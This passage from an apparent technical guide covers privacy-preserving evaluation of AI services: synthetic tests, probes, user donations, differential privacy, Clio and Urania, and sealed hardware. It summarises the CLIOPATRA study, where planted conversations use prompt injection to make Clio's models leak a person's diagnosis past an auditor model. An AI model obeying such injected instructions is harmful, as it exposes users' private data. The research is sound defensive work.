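More than 1,000 of these test cases run in under ten minutes, so Canva can repeat the whole run over 300 times in the two or three days that one experiment with real users takes. Cotterill reports "robust alignment" between the synthetic tests and live experiments, both for changes that helped and for changes that hurt, but gives no figures. This comparison justifies the method, because live experiments measure real users' success without anyone reading their designs.

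Synthetic data can only match the statistics that someone thought to measure. Canva's synthetic designs had realistic types and lengths, but a real design might mix two languages or consist mainly of text inside an image. GPT-4o also didn't always follow instructions. When Canva asked for titles of 12 to 15 words, some had only nine or ten. Cotterill suggests that titles that long may be rare in real designs. Canva could check this by counting the words in real titles, which would be safer than inferring it from GPT-4o's output.

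For contracts, an operator could have a model write leases with known effective dates, then run the extractor and the judge on them. Measuring the judge's specificity requires wrong answers. The extractor's own mistakes are a better test than randomly altered dates, because a random date is much easier to reject than a signing date that appears in the same lease. An extractor with 85% accuracy would make about 60 mistakes on 400 synthetic fields. Synthetic leases are probably tidier than real ones, though, so the extractor may make fewer mistakes and the judge may catch a larger share of them.

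It's also risky to use the same model for several of these jobs. Canva's search system contained no language model, so GPT-4o couldn't favour its own work there. *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* demonstrates the risk with Umbrela, a tool in which a language model grades search results. Umbrela and human assessors disagreed about which of two search systems was better in about 8% of pairs. This rose to 18% when Umbrela reordered each system's results before grading them. Reordering improved the results, but twelve systems scored above 0.95 according to Umbrela and only 0.68 to 0.72 according to people.

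Box's judge could cause the same problem because it returns corrected values. If Box gave those values to customers and then had the same judge score them, the scores would be close to perfect however many mistakes remained. *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* also describes a safer arrangement at Valence, which offers AI coaching for workplaces. Valence uses separate models to write and score replies, and calibrates the scores against human-labelled data.

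Some operators generate synthetic text from users' real text under differential privacy, which the next section covers.

### Probes sent to the live system

A *probe* is a fixed test input that the operator sends to the live system on a schedule. It passes through the same text converter, passage selection and model as a customer's lease. Because a probe contains no user data, the operator can keep all of its content, and ordinary software can check the system's answer against the known correct one. If the converter starts turning "1st" into "lst", a probe containing "1st" will reveal the fault, and an engineer can read the converted text.

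Probes are also statistically efficient because the operator reuses the same inputs each time. Suppose the system answers 170 of 200 probes correctly before an update and 161 afterwards. If the two runs are treated as separate samples, chance could easily explain the difference (*p* ≈ 0.23). But the operator can compare each probe with its earlier result. If ten probes went from right to wrong and only one from wrong to right, chance would produce a split at least this uneven only about 1.2% of the time.

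A system that caches answers may answer a repeated probe with the previous day's result, so the operator has to turn off caching for probes or vary them slightly. The operator should also leave probes out of its usage figures. Sending 200 probes an hour adds 4,800 requests a day, which would be almost a third of the total at a service with 10,000 real requests a day.

Several recent studies use probes to check whether a provider has changed its model without notice. Pinning a version doesn't rule this out. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) notes that providers may change the software and hardware that run a model, or modify the model itself in response to new attacks.

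*You've Changed* (2025) compares responses to a fixed set of prompts sent at different times, using a Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. The test can reliably show whether both sets of responses came from the same model and can also detect subtle instructions that an attacker has added to the prompt, but it needs fairly large samples of text.

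*Log Probability Tracking* detects changes in a model from the probabilities it assigns to possible next tokens, which some providers return with the answer. These probabilities vary a little between identical requests, so the method uses statistical tests to separate this noise from a real change. It can detect a single step of fine-tuning, a much smaller change than most users would notice in the text.

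*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) presents a method for detecting changes to a model from its output alone, while keeping the number of queries low. The method records the model's behaviour once and later tests whether new output still comes from the same model. The evaluation covered realistic updates, including fine-tuning and pruning (removing parts of the model), as well as live services. Combining several prompts improved the results.

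A model can change without getting worse, so an operator also needs probes with known answers. A sensitive test for changes could run every hour and trigger the larger set of 200 probes whenever it detects a change.

Probes miss any change in what users send. If customers start uploading scanned German leases and the extractor fails on most of them, English probes will give the same results as before. Faulkner and colleagues make the same objection to studies that audit live systems with inputs written by researchers.

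### Examples that users volunteer

Some users will share a document when something goes wrong. A button labelled "Report this answer and share the document" could send the operator a real lease, with the customer's permission and often with a correction. These reports are the only substitute for labelled production data that comes from live traffic.

User reports are a biased sample because users decide what to report. They mostly report failures, so the share of correct answers among the reports can't be used to estimate the overall success rate. Reports of wrong answers can still help measure the judge's specificity, which depends only on wrong outputs, but users report only the errors they notice.

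Suppose half of the extractor's errors are obvious and half are subtle, and the judge catches 90% of the obvious ones and 50% of the subtle ones. Its specificity, the share of all errors it catches, is then 0.70. If users report obvious errors four times as often as subtle ones, the judge will catch 82% of the reported errors. If the correction formula uses this 0.82 as the specificity, it turns a pass rate of 81% into an estimated accuracy of 87.5%, when the true accuracy is 85%.

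Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings aren't a reliable way to choose or label examples either. According to *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026), users' evaluations of language models reflect their expectations more than the models' performance. Customers may approve a mediocre extraction because they expected little, or complain about a good one because they believed the advertising.

The operator can reduce this bias by asking for all of a customer's documents from a certain week, whether or not the answers were right. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella similarly collected complete ChatGPT histories, so participants didn't pick out individual conversations. A program on each participant's computer removed names and contact details before the upload.

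Complete histories don't remove the bias in who takes part. Two thirds of Roy Chowdhury and Garimella's participants were men, and the researchers think their sample probably contains less work-related use than a sample of office workers would. Law firms and hospitals may never donate any contracts, even if they send the most difficult ones.

Request records can show some of these differences. If 10% of all requests involve scans but only 2% of volunteered ones do, the operator can give each volunteered scan five times its normal weight. Weighting doesn't help with differences that the records don't capture, or with kinds of document that nobody volunteers.

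### Combining the substitutes

Probes and judge scores are more useful together because they respond to different changes.

| Judge's score on live traffic | Accuracy on probes | Likely explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Falls | Falls | The system got worse |
| Falls | Steady | Users' requests changed, the judge changed, or a fault affects only documents unlike the probes |
| Steady | Falls | The system got worse, but the judge misses it or the fault rarely affects live requests |
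| Steady | Steady | Nothing changed, or the judge is missing errors on a new kind of document |

To tell these explanations apart, the operator can also have the judge regularly re-score a fixed set of saved probe answers, as in Li's check for whether the judge has changed.

Counts by field type make labelled data from elsewhere more useful. Suppose the judge's specificity on public contracts is 0.80 for dates and 0.55 for renewal terms. A single average would go out of date whenever the mix of errors shifted. The operator can instead correct the pass rate for each type separately, then weight the corrected rates by each type's current share of requests. This accounts for changes in the mix, but not for dates or renewal terms becoming harder to extract.

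The operator needs new examples when customers start sending new kinds of document. If request records show that scanned German leases have grown from 2% to 15% of traffic, the operator can quickly write synthetic leases to add to its probes and ask customers to donate a few real ones. If the judge's specificity has fallen from 0.70 to 0.50 on these leases, the operator would need about 45 wrong outputs for an 80% chance of detecting the fall. If 80% of outputs are correct, getting 45 wrong ones takes about 225 donated fields. Six leases with 40 fields each would supply enough, but a few fields from each of many leases would be better because mistakes within a lease tend to be related.

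The operator can then compare the judge's error rates on the donated and synthetic leases. If the rates are similar, the operator can use synthetic leases for routine checks and ask customers for new donations only occasionally. If the judge makes far fewer errors on the synthetic leases, engineers can read the donated ones to find out what the synthetic ones lack.

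## What aggregates leak and how added noise limits it

Engineers can read donated leases because the customers agreed to it. For the rest of live traffic they see only aggregates, but an aggregate can still reveal what one customer uploaded. This matters even if the dashboard never leaves the company, because the engineers who watch it aren't allowed to read those other documents.

### How counts and averages expose one customer

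Suppose a dashboard counts requests by document type and country, and the operator has only one customer in Norway. A count of three insolvency filings from Norway shows that this customer is dealing with insolvencies. The average judge score for the group is also that customer's average score.

Removing the Norwegian row doesn't help if someone can calculate it from other totals. Suppose the dashboard still shows a success rate of 82% on 400 renewal-term requests worldwide, and 85% on the 360 requests from outside Norway. Those rates correspond to 328 and 306 successes, so subtraction shows that the Norwegian customer sent 40 requests and 22 succeeded. Both totals cover many customers, so checking the size of each group separately wouldn't catch the problem.

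Percentages can reveal a hidden count. Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) gives the example of 100 conversations, of which 70% show low frustration and 29% medium frustration. The figure for high frustration is withheld because the group is too small, but readers can work out by subtraction that the group contains one conversation.

An aggregate over a large group can still reveal something about each member if the members are all alike. If a report shows that all 60 contracts uploaded from one town were redundancy agreements, anyone who knows that a local company uploaded a contract can tell that it was a redundancy agreement.

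Free-text summaries are riskier than counts because the model that writes them can copy a rare detail. The summary "Customers asked about break-up fees in a merger of two Danish dairies" identifies the deal even if it covers dozens of requests.

### Minimum group sizes and fake records

The usual protection is to publish a group only if it has at least *k* members. This is based on *k-anonymity*, which requires each person's published attributes to match those of at least *k* − 1 others. The operator should count customers instead of requests, since one customer who uploads 500 leases could otherwise meet the threshold alone.

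The minimum-customer rule fails if some of the customers are fake. Suppose the minimum is 20, and someone opens 19 accounts and uploads an insolvency filing from each. If the insolvency category then appears on a published chart, they learn that at least one other customer has uploaded such a filing. A higher minimum means the attacker needs more fake accounts, but it doesn't prevent the attack. Damien Desfontaines, a privacy researcher, notes in *Research highlight* that this weakness has been known for decades.

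How much this matters depends on the service. Opening 19 accounts is easy on a free chatbot, but much harder on a service that checks each business before selling it a subscription.

### How Clio summarises conversations

Anthropic's Clio, now called Anthropic Insights, produces free-text summaries of conversations that its analysts don't read. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024) describe the system in *Clio*. It has four main stages:

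1. Claude answers a question about each conversation, such as what task the user wants done. The prompt tells it to leave out private information.
2. Software groups similar answers into clusters, and drops any cluster with too few conversations or too few accounts.
3. Claude reads a sample of the answers in each cluster and writes a title and a short summary, again without private information.
4. Another model, the *auditor*, rates each summary from 1 (identifies a person) to 5 (identifies nobody). Software removes summaries rated 1 or 2.

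Analysts see the titles, summaries and sizes of the clusters. Because the clusters come from the data, they can reveal uses that nobody listed in advance. Tamkin and colleagues estimated that this analysis costs about $49 per 100,000 conversations.

Clio works on stored conversations, so it suits an eyes-off arrangement. Under zero retention, the operator could run Stage 1 during each request but would have to keep the free-text answers for the later stages. Some of those answers would contain private information.

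Tamkin and colleagues used an automated auditor to measure how much private information from 5,000 conversations remained at each stage. The auditor flagged private information in about 10% of the raw conversations and 1.5% of the Stage 1 answers. Almost all of the final summaries scored 5, and none scored 3 or below. The auditor had classified 98% of 1,237 test examples correctly, but the private examples were harmless summaries with invented personal details added. These tests did not include deliberate attempts to make the system leak.

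Tamkin and colleagues thought formal privacy guarantees would be hard to apply to such detailed text. They relied instead on several imperfect layers of protection, expecting that private information would rarely get past all of them.

### The CLIOPATRA attack

Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) tested this expectation in *CLIOPATRA*. Their attacker knows a few facts about someone and wants to learn that person's medical condition. The attacker adds conversations designed to be clustered with that person's. These conversations also contain instructions that manipulate the models in the pipeline (*prompt injection*). The attacker then looks for the condition in the summaries.

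Annamalai and colleagues wrote 100 synthetic medical conversations and tested their attack on a local copy of Clio. They attacked each conversation separately, placing it among 1,000 real conversations from WildChat. The attacker knew the synthetic patient's age, gender and one symptom, and had a list of possible diseases. In the version of the attack below, the attacker names a disease only if a summary reveals one.

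| Models running the copy of Clio | Conversations where the attacker named a disease | Correct when named |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 65% | 98.4% |
| LLaMA | 20% | 100% |
| Gemma | 19% | 100% |
| Claude | 17% | 100% |

Guesses based only on the known facts were right 22% of the time. An attacker using Claude therefore names fewer diseases than a guesser would get right, but knows which answers to trust.

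The attack succeeds less often in larger datasets. With Claude models and five known symptoms, it extracted the disease from 26% of the target conversations among 1,000 others, 8% among 10,000 and 2% among 100,000. Even the 2% rate exposed two people's diagnoses, so a low average doesn't mean everyone is protected.

Annamalai and colleagues gave Clio's auditor 163 summaries that revealed a disease. It flagged none of them and gave more than half the top privacy score. It treated age, gender and common symptoms as non-identifying, which is true of each separately but not of the combination. Its earlier 98% accuracy came from a test that included more obvious details, such as names and addresses.

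Annamalai and colleagues think similar attacks could work on other systems. OpenAI's study of ChatGPT used fixed categories and published only results covering at least 100 users. Fixed categories make it much harder to extract free text, but planted accounts could still help a small group reach the 100-user minimum, a possibility Annamalai and colleagues did not test.

### Anthropic's response and the 2026 audit

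When Annamalai and colleagues reported the attack, Anthropic commented on how feasible it was, acknowledged the general risk and described protections it was exploring, including better filters for sensitive content.

Anthropic has since shared more of Clio's output. Its *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) describes a pilot in which groups at Stanford, Oxford and METR, an independent AI evaluator, each designed a study of about 250,000 conversations. The researchers received only aggregates, which Anthropic also published. Anthropic staff reviewed every cluster summary before sharing the aggregates.

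Anthropic also gave the summaries to privacy specialists at Imperial College London, who had two weeks to try to identify users. They identified no one, but they linked one cluster to a popular open-source project because the cluster's description repeated distinctive phrases from the software. Anthropic plans to substantially raise the minimum number of users per cluster.

Anthropic thinks outsiders could plant conversations, but that doing so is too difficult to be worthwhile. It publishes a study's dates only after the study, so an outsider wouldn't know when to plant them. The conversations would also have to land in a random sample, form a large enough cluster, and pass automated and human review. Anthropic treats malicious researchers as a separate threat, and relies on reviewing their study designs and running the studies on WildChat first.

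Annamalai and colleagues object that this leaves out the combination of the two. A researcher, or someone the researcher knows, could learn about a study early enough to plant conversations. The main remaining protection would then be the difficulty of planting enough of them, but they cite reports that malicious actors already send conversations on that scale.

The audit doesn't settle this disagreement. The specialists received finished summaries, so they could test whether the text identified anyone, but not whether planted conversations could have changed it. Random sampling probably protects people better than the experiments suggest, because the experiments always included the target's conversation. An attacker can send more conversations but can't make the target's more likely to be sampled. Someone who attacks many people could still succeed with a few.

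Ted suggested that Clio might not need a formal guarantee in practice, partly because Anthropic wasn't sharing the data publicly. That reason is weaker now that Anthropic publishes cluster summaries from outside studies.

### Differential privacy and the Laplace mechanism

Differential privacy doesn't depend on predicting what an attacker knows or can plant. It limits how much any one record can affect what the operator publishes. A randomised procedure *M* is ε-differentially private if, for any two datasets *D* and *D*′ that differ by one record, and any set of possible results *E*,

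Pr[*M*(*D*) ∈ *E*] ≤ *e*^ε × Pr[*M*(*D*′) ∈ *E*]

A smaller ε gives stronger protection. At ε = 0.1, including a record can make any result at most 1.105 times as likely. Someone who thought there was a 50% chance that a particular request was in the data could become at most 52.5% sure after seeing the result. At ε = 1, the limit is 73%. Many systems use a slightly weaker guarantee that adds a tiny number, δ, to the right-hand side.

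The *Laplace mechanism* achieves this for counts by adding random noise *x*, usually close to zero, with probability density proportional to exp(−|*x*| / *b*). The scale *b* is the most that one record can change the count, divided by ε. One request changes a count by at most 1, so *b* = 1/ε. Changing the true count by 1 then changes the probability of any result by a factor of at most *e*^ε, as the definition requires.

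The standard deviation of the noise is √2 × *b*. At ε = 0.1 this is about 14, however many requests the count covers.

| ε | Standard deviation on a count | As a share of 10,000 requests | As a share of 40 requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 14.1 | 0.14 points | 35 points |
| 1 | 1.4 | 0.014 points | 3.5 points |
| 10 | 0.14 | 0.0014 points | 0.35 points |

At an assumed 10,000 requests a day, noise with ε = 0.1 would widen the daily margin of error for Box's success rate only from ±0.75 to about ±0.80 percentage points, including sampling error. For a field type with 220 requests a day, the margin would grow from ±5 to about ±14 points. Both calculations treat the number of requests as public. Judge scores between 0 and 1 need no more noise than counts, because one score changes their sum by at most 1.

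Fake records no longer help an attacker much. In the insolvency example, the attacker who planted 19 filings would see a count of 19 or 20 with noise added, and noise with a standard deviation of 14 hides the difference.

### Repeated releases and the protected unit

The noise hides the Norwegian customer less well. The totals of 400 and 360 would each get separate noise, so their difference would average 40, with a standard deviation of 20. That still suggests a customer with dozens of requests, because this guarantee covers only one request at a time.

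Protecting larger units takes more noise. A lease with a 40-field template adds 40 to the field-type counts, so hiding the whole lease at ε = 0.1 requires *b* = 400 and a standard deviation of 566 on each count. Hiding a customer requires a limit on each customer's contribution. *Differentially Private Semantic Plans for Aggregate Insight Generation* (Razeghi, 2026) adds up each user's contributions and scales them down if the total exceeds a fixed cap. With a cap of 20, a customer who sends 300 date requests and 200 money requests counts as 12 and 8. The cap limits the noise but makes large customers count for less than their real share of traffic.

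Publishing a number repeatedly also weakens the protection. If a dashboard adds fresh noise at every refresh, someone can average the values from 100 refreshes and reduce the noise's standard deviation from 14 to 1.4. The operator should draw the noise once and store the result.

When the same record affects several releases, their values of ε add up. Suppose each release has an ε of 0.1. A request that appears only in Monday's count has a total of 0.1. If it also appears in separate releases for field types and judge scores, the total is 0.3. If the operator updates a 30-day rolling average daily, the request affects 30 releases, for a total of 3.

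A customer who uses the service every day appears in every daily count, so the total after a year is 36.5. The definition would then allow a result to become 7 × 10¹⁵ times as likely because of that customer, which is not a meaningful limit. *SHIP* (Chen, Ni and colleagues, 2026) uses a more precise accounting method that would bring the yearly total down to about 12 with δ at one in a million, which is still very high.

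If an operator limits each customer's total privacy loss to 1 per year and caps customers at 20 requests a day, daily counts need noise with a standard deviation of about 10,300, more than the 10,000 requests they cover. Monthly counts with a cap of 600 need almost the same noise, but that is only 3.4% of the 300,000 requests they cover. A business service with a few large customers can therefore hide a customer's contribution in a monthly report, but probably not on a daily dashboard that has to detect faults.

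### Urania, a private alternative to Clio

*URANIA* (Liu, Cohen and colleagues, 2025), a system from Google Research, applies differential privacy to text summaries. It groups conversations with a differentially private clustering method, then adds noise to each cluster's size and skips the small clusters. A language model chooses up to five keywords for each sampled conversation from a list of about 200. The system adds noise to the keyword counts, and another model writes a summary from each cluster's most frequent keywords.

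Knop and Liu (2025) explain in *A differentially private framework for gaining insights into AI chatbot use* that the model that writes the summaries receives only the keywords. It therefore can't copy a detail from a conversation or follow instructions hidden in one. Anything computed from a differentially private result without going back to the data keeps the same privacy guarantee.

Clio's code isn't public, so Liu and colleagues built Simple-Clio, a simplified version without privacy guarantees, and ran it and Urania on a public collection of chats. They measured what share of Simple-Clio's topics Urania also found. Each total below is the sum of the ε values for clustering, cluster sizes, keyword counts and the keyword list.

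| Total ε | Simple-Clio's topics that Urania found |
|---|---|
| No noise | 90.7% |
| 17 | 72.3% |
| 14 | 46.1% |
| 8 | 27.1% |
| 5 | 7.8% |

The number of clusters fell from about 3,700 at the weakest privacy setting to about 300 at the strongest. All four settings allow far more leakage than the ε of 0.1 in the earlier examples.

A language-model judge nevertheless preferred Urania's summaries in 62–70% of comparisons. This is weak evidence of quality, because both systems averaged below 1.4 out of 5 when a judge scored their summaries separately. When a user asked whether the assistant spoke Russian, Simple-Clio summarized the conversation as "Russian Language Support and Communication", and Urania summarized it as "AI-Powered Applications and Open Source Technology". Liu and colleagues suggest that people might notice such losses more than the judge did.

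They also tested whether the summaries revealed that a sensitive conversation was in the data. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect detection, their test scored 0.53 against Urania at ε = 21 and 0.58 against Simple-Clio. Because the test barely worked even on Simple-Clio, which is unprotected, the low score against Urania is little evidence that Urania's protection works. In CLIOPATRA, a more demanding test, the diseases inferred from Urania's summaries at ε = 25 were correct 15–51% of the time, depending on the models, compared with 100% for Clio. At ε = 50 this rose to 58–100%. Annamalai and colleagues consider both values of ε too high for real use.

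*URANIA* proves only that ε limits the influence of a single conversation, although Knop and Liu say it limits the influence of any single user. A user with ten conversations gets a much weaker guarantee.

Clusters also make trends hard to track. Anthropic warns that two runs of Clio on the same data produce different clusters, and recommends fixed categories for measuring how common something is. Razeghi fixes the list of concepts before looking at the private data, so each concept means the same thing in every report. In tests on Amazon and Yelp reviews, with noise added to protect each reviewer, the ten concepts with the highest noisy totals covered nearly as much of the content as the true top ten.

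A fixed list of categories misses new uses, but adding categories from private data can leak information, because a name like "Project Falcon" can itself be revealing. Chen and colleagues add a category only if its noisy count passes a threshold. The threshold rises when several attributes share the same privacy budget (the total ε or equivalent). Under their formula, a budget that sets a threshold of about 6 records for one attribute sets it at about 17 for each attribute when ten share the budget, so rare categories are dropped. SHIP prompts a language model to suggest the missing categories from general knowledge. On WildChat, its answers to factual questions about the data were 12.7 percentage points more accurate than those of the best alternative.

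### How much support a published statement needs

Noise can also make a report wrong. If it pushes an unrelated keyword to the top of a cluster, the summary will describe something users never discussed. *PrivCert* (Takahashi and Hiraoka, 2026) addresses this by publishing a statement only if enough private records support it.

For example, an operator might want to publish "Customers often ask for renewal terms in scanned leases" only if at least 500 of 10,000 requests match, and accept a 5% chance of publishing it when fewer do. How many matching requests are needed for at least a 50% chance of publication?

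The definition of differential privacy gives a minimum. At 499 matches, the chance of publication can be at most 5%. Each additional match can multiply that chance by at most *e*^ε, and getting from 5% to 50% takes a factor of 10. The number of additional matches must therefore be at least ln(10) / ε. For any error rate β below 50%, the minimum is

*k* = (1/ε) × ln(1 / (2β)), rounded up

At ε = 1 and β = 5%, the minimum margin is 3 records, so the statement needs 502 matches. If the same budget covers 100 statements, each gets ε = 0.01 and the minimum margin rises to 231 records, so each statement needs 730 matches. Takahashi and Hiraoka prove that the Laplace mechanism comes within one record of this minimum. Raising the chance of publication to 95% requires about twice the margin.

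The margin does not shrink with the dataset, so it matters more in smaller ones. With 1,000 requests, 100 statements and the same 5% threshold, a statement would need 280 matches, or 28% of all requests.

Some sets of statements don't require splitting the budget this way. If each request has exactly one field type, changing one request affects at most two of the 18 counts, so the operator doesn't have to divide the budget by 18. Splitting adds substantial noise when one request can support many statements at once.

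The 5% error rate applies to each unsupported statement, so more than 5% of published statements can be unsupported. In a test on WildChat with a total ε of 1, PrivCert published only 2.2% of the unsupported statements it considered, but it published so few statements that about 30% of them were unsupported. At a total ε of 10, that share fell to 1.4%. To limit the chance of any unsupported statement in a 100-statement report to 5%, the operator could divide the error rate by 100 as well, which raises the minimum margin from 231 records to 691.

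Without a check that enough records support each statement, differentially private text can mislead. At a total ε of 10, 62–73% of the statements from three other differentially private text generators lacked enough support in WildChat. Takahashi and Hiraoka caution that the methods produce different kinds of statements, so these figures don't rank them fairly. PrivCert also relies on a language model to decide which records match a statement, and its guarantee doesn't cover that model's mistakes.

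### Synthetic data made from private documents

An operator can also use differential privacy to generate synthetic documents that resemble users' real ones. In a method called Aug-PE, a language model writes candidate texts, and each private document counts as one vote for the candidate it most resembles. Software adds noise to the vote counts, and the model writes variations on the candidates with the most votes. Engineers can read the synthetic documents and use them as test inputs.

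Statistics from synthetic documents may not hold for the real ones. When Takahashi and Hiraoka checked statements against synthetic data from a method like Aug-PE, with a support threshold of 10%, they published 9.2% of the statements that lacked enough support in the original data. That fell to 0.1% when they checked the original data directly. They published a similar share of statements overall either way, so the number published did not reveal the errors. If 12% of synthetic leases have no renewal date, the operator should confirm that figure with a noisy count of customers' real leases, which uses more of the privacy budget.

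## Scoring content inside sealed hardware

Differential privacy protects customers from people who see the published totals, but not from whoever runs the computer that adds the noise. That computer processes the raw leases before adding noise, so an administrator could copy them. Sealed processing hides the leases from the operator too, and lets users' devices check this before sending anything.

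### What the hardware encrypts and signs

On an ordinary server, encryption can protect a lease while it is stored or sent over the network, but it must be decrypted before a model can read it. Anyone who controls the operating system can then read the lease from memory. A trusted execution environment stops that person from reading or altering what runs inside it. In the systems described here, it is usually a whole virtual machine, which is a simulated computer running on a physical one. The processor encrypts the virtual machine's memory with a key it never reveals to the rest of the server.

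The user's device also needs proof that it is talking to such an environment and not to an ordinary server. *Remote attestation* provides this proof. Meta's *Private Processing for WhatsApp* (2025) explains how it works for sealed AI features such as message summaries, which run on AMD processors:

1. When the virtual machine starts, the processor calculates a hash of the software it loads, called a *measurement*. Any change to the software changes the measurement.
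2. Each piece of software checks the next one before loading it, up to the application that will read the messages.
3. The virtual machine creates a pair of encryption keys. The private key never leaves it.
4. The processor signs a report that contains the measurement, its own firmware versions and a hash of the public key. The signing key is unique to the chip, and AMD certifies it.
5. The user's device checks the signature and looks for the software in a public log of approved versions. If everything matches, it encrypts the messages so that only the virtual machine can read them.

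The device also sends a random number that the report has to include, so an attacker can't reuse an old report.

Attestation identifies the software but doesn't show that it is harmless. The processor would sign a valid report for a program that emailed every message to a competitor. Someone has to examine the software, which is why operators publish it and record a hash of each version in the log. An operator could still release a harmful version, but doing so would leave evidence. Meta lets eligible researchers examine its programs, but it keeps its models and system prompts private and logs only their hashes.

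Attestation also covers only what is measured. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) advises developers to measure critical data and never to trust unmeasured data. If the filter that removes private text from logs were outside the measured software, the operator could switch it off without anyone noticing. Meta builds its log filter into the measured software.

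### Whom users still have to trust

Users still have to trust the chip's manufacturer, because it could certify a fake chip. Cheu and colleagues, who describe Google's sealed analytics system, assume that the manufacturer and Google are independent and don't collude.

The hardware also has to withstand attacks. In a *side-channel attack*, the attacker infers secrets from indirect signs such as how long a computation takes. According to Meta, AMD considers certain side-channel attacks outside the scope of its protection. Gascón and Raykova (2026), in *Private analytics via zero-trust aggregation*, expect researchers to keep finding new ones. Physical access is another risk, because the NVIDIA chips that Meta uses don't encrypt their own memory or the links between them. Meta relies partly on how hard these are to tap.

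The manufacturer isn't independent if one company makes the chips, runs the data centre and writes the software. Google's Private AI Compute, which handles AI requests from phones, runs Gemini models on Google's own chips. Google hired the security firm NCC Group to review it. In *Private AI Compute in the Cloud*, Anderson, Bakos Lang and colleagues (2025) concluded that the system strongly protects users against rogue employees, but that Google as an organisation could still expose their data. They consider this unavoidable, since whoever builds the hardware can add a hidden way to copy data out.

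Apple reduces its dependence on any single manufacturer for the servers it uses in Google's cloud. For components that could leak user data if compromised, at least two independent vendors must back the attestation.

### Google's analytics system, from upload to published total

Google uses its sealed analytics system to study Recorder, an app on Pixel phones that transcribes and summarises recordings. A transcript goes through six steps:

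1. The phone downloads an encryption key from a *key service*. It checks that the service runs in a trusted execution environment and that its software is in a public log.
2. The phone encrypts the transcript, attaches an *access policy* that lists the programs allowed to process it, and uploads both to ordinary storage. The phone can then go offline.
3. When a program asks for the key to the transcript, the key service checks the program's attestation against the policy.
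4. Gemma 3 4B, a small open model from Google, reads the transcript and returns a category such as "Reminder". The software resets the model after every upload so that nothing carries over to the next.
5. Other approved programs limit how much each upload can contribute, add up the categories and add noise to the totals.
6. The totals are still encrypted at this point. The key service releases the key to them only after it has recorded that the analysis used these uploads.

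The phone verifies only the key service, which then verifies every other program. Google can therefore process the transcript long after the phone has disconnected.

Every phone checks that its own policy is in the public log, so Google can't show experts a strict policy while giving a few phones a lax one. The code is open source, and anyone can compile it and compare the result with the logged hashes, but this protects users only if someone does.

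The access policy sets ε, δ and the number of times an analysis may use an upload, but it doesn't include Gemma's prompt. *Toward provably private insights into AI use* (Lagzdin and Ramage, 2025) explains that analysts can change the prompt frequently because the noise protects users whatever the question. If an analyst asked whether a transcript mentioned Jane Doe, the noise would hide a single "yes".

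### The budget record and key expiry

Noise protects people only if the operator can't repeat an analysis until the noise averages out. If the operator recorded how much of the privacy budget it had used in an ordinary database, someone could restore an old backup and start again. Google's key service keeps this record in the same sealed memory as the decryption keys, so restarting the whole service to clear the record would also destroy the keys and make the uploads permanently unreadable.

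The record can be very short, such as a note that all data from before a certain date has no budget left. In Cheu and colleagues' sample policy, each upload can be used only once, so an operator who wanted both topics and judge scores for the same transcripts would have to request them in a single analysis.

The keys also expire. Once the key service erases a key, the uploads encrypted with it become unreadable, even if copies remain in storage. Intermediate results can't outlast the uploads they came from.

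Expiry depends on a clock that Google controls, because a trusted source of time is hard to provide at this scale. If Google set the clock far back, phones would treat new keys as expired and stop uploading. If it set the clock far ahead, the key service would erase existing keys early. Google therefore has a reason to keep the clock accurate, but outsiders can't verify that data expires on schedule.

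### Setting contribution limits automatically

Limiting what each upload can contribute reduces the noise required, as does the earlier cap on each customer's requests. Suppose an operator counts the field types in contract templates, and most templates have three but a few have 18. A limit of 18 would require six times as much noise as a limit of three, but the lower limit would make the totals too low.

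An analyst who can't see the data doesn't know what limit to set on each upload's contribution. Google's system therefore takes a random sample of the uploads, estimates the 83rd percentile of their contributions, and uses that as the limit. Cheu and colleagues choose the sample size so that the limit has a 90% chance of falling between the 73rd and 93rd percentiles. The system leaves the sampled uploads out of the final totals, so choosing the limit doesn't use any of the other uploads' privacy budget.

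The percentile itself needs noise, because an exact value could reveal what one person uploaded. Suppose Alice's upload counts towards either one category or two. An attacker who runs the servers could mix it with 82 fake uploads that have one category and 17 that have two. If the 100 category counts are sorted from smallest to largest, the 83rd is 1 if Alice's upload has one category and 2 if it has two.

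Automatic tuning works best with a lot of data. With ε = 1, Cheu and colleagues' formulas require a sample of about 5,000 uploads to set one limit. That is 5% of a batch of 100,000 uploads, but half the daily traffic of a service that gets 10,000 requests a day.

### What Google has published about Recorder

Recorder's developers wanted to know whether people used the app for notes to themselves, reminders or business meetings. Phones upload some transcripts from users who have turned on the "Improve for everyone" setting. Google has published a chart of the topics, made with ε = 1, but not δ. In a June 2026 talk, *Towards Provably Private Insights into GenAI Use*, Tandon reports that Google's production systems process up to about 100,000 inputs in a batch.

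In a batch of 100,000 transcripts, noise hardly affects the counts for common topics. If each transcript counts towards one topic, Laplace noise at ε = 1 has a standard deviation of about 1.4 transcripts. If Gemma misclassified 5% of transcripts, 5,000 would be in the wrong category. The chart's accuracy therefore depends almost entirely on how well Gemma classifies transcripts, and Google has not published its error rate.

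A judge could also run inside the sealed environment. The phone would upload the transcript and the app's summary of it. The judge would compare the two, and only noisy totals of its verdicts would leave the environment. Lagzdin and Ramage write that the system can score summaries this way and that developers could use the results to improve the model on the phone, but they report no scores or comparison with human ratings. They also list "auto-rating" among the analyses that faster chips will make possible, and Tandon still listed it as future work in 2026.

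If Google runs such a judge, it will have to measure the judge's errors on donated or synthetic recordings, because nobody can read users' transcripts.

### Limits of Google's system

In June 2026, Google's production systems still used only ordinary processors, running Gemma 3 4B. Tandon describes speed and memory as significant obstacles to using models with more than 20 billion parameters. Google plans to use sealed graphics chips and its own AI chips, but until then a fairly small model would score Recorder's summaries.

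The privacy guarantee has the same gap as Urania's. Lagzdin and Ramage describe the chart's ε of 1 as "user-level", but it covers a single upload, so the total ε for someone with ten uploads could reach 10. Cheu and colleagues say that analysts who want to protect users must schedule uploads carefully, and plan to include a user ID in the encrypted part of each upload so that the sealed software can group a user's uploads before it adds noise.

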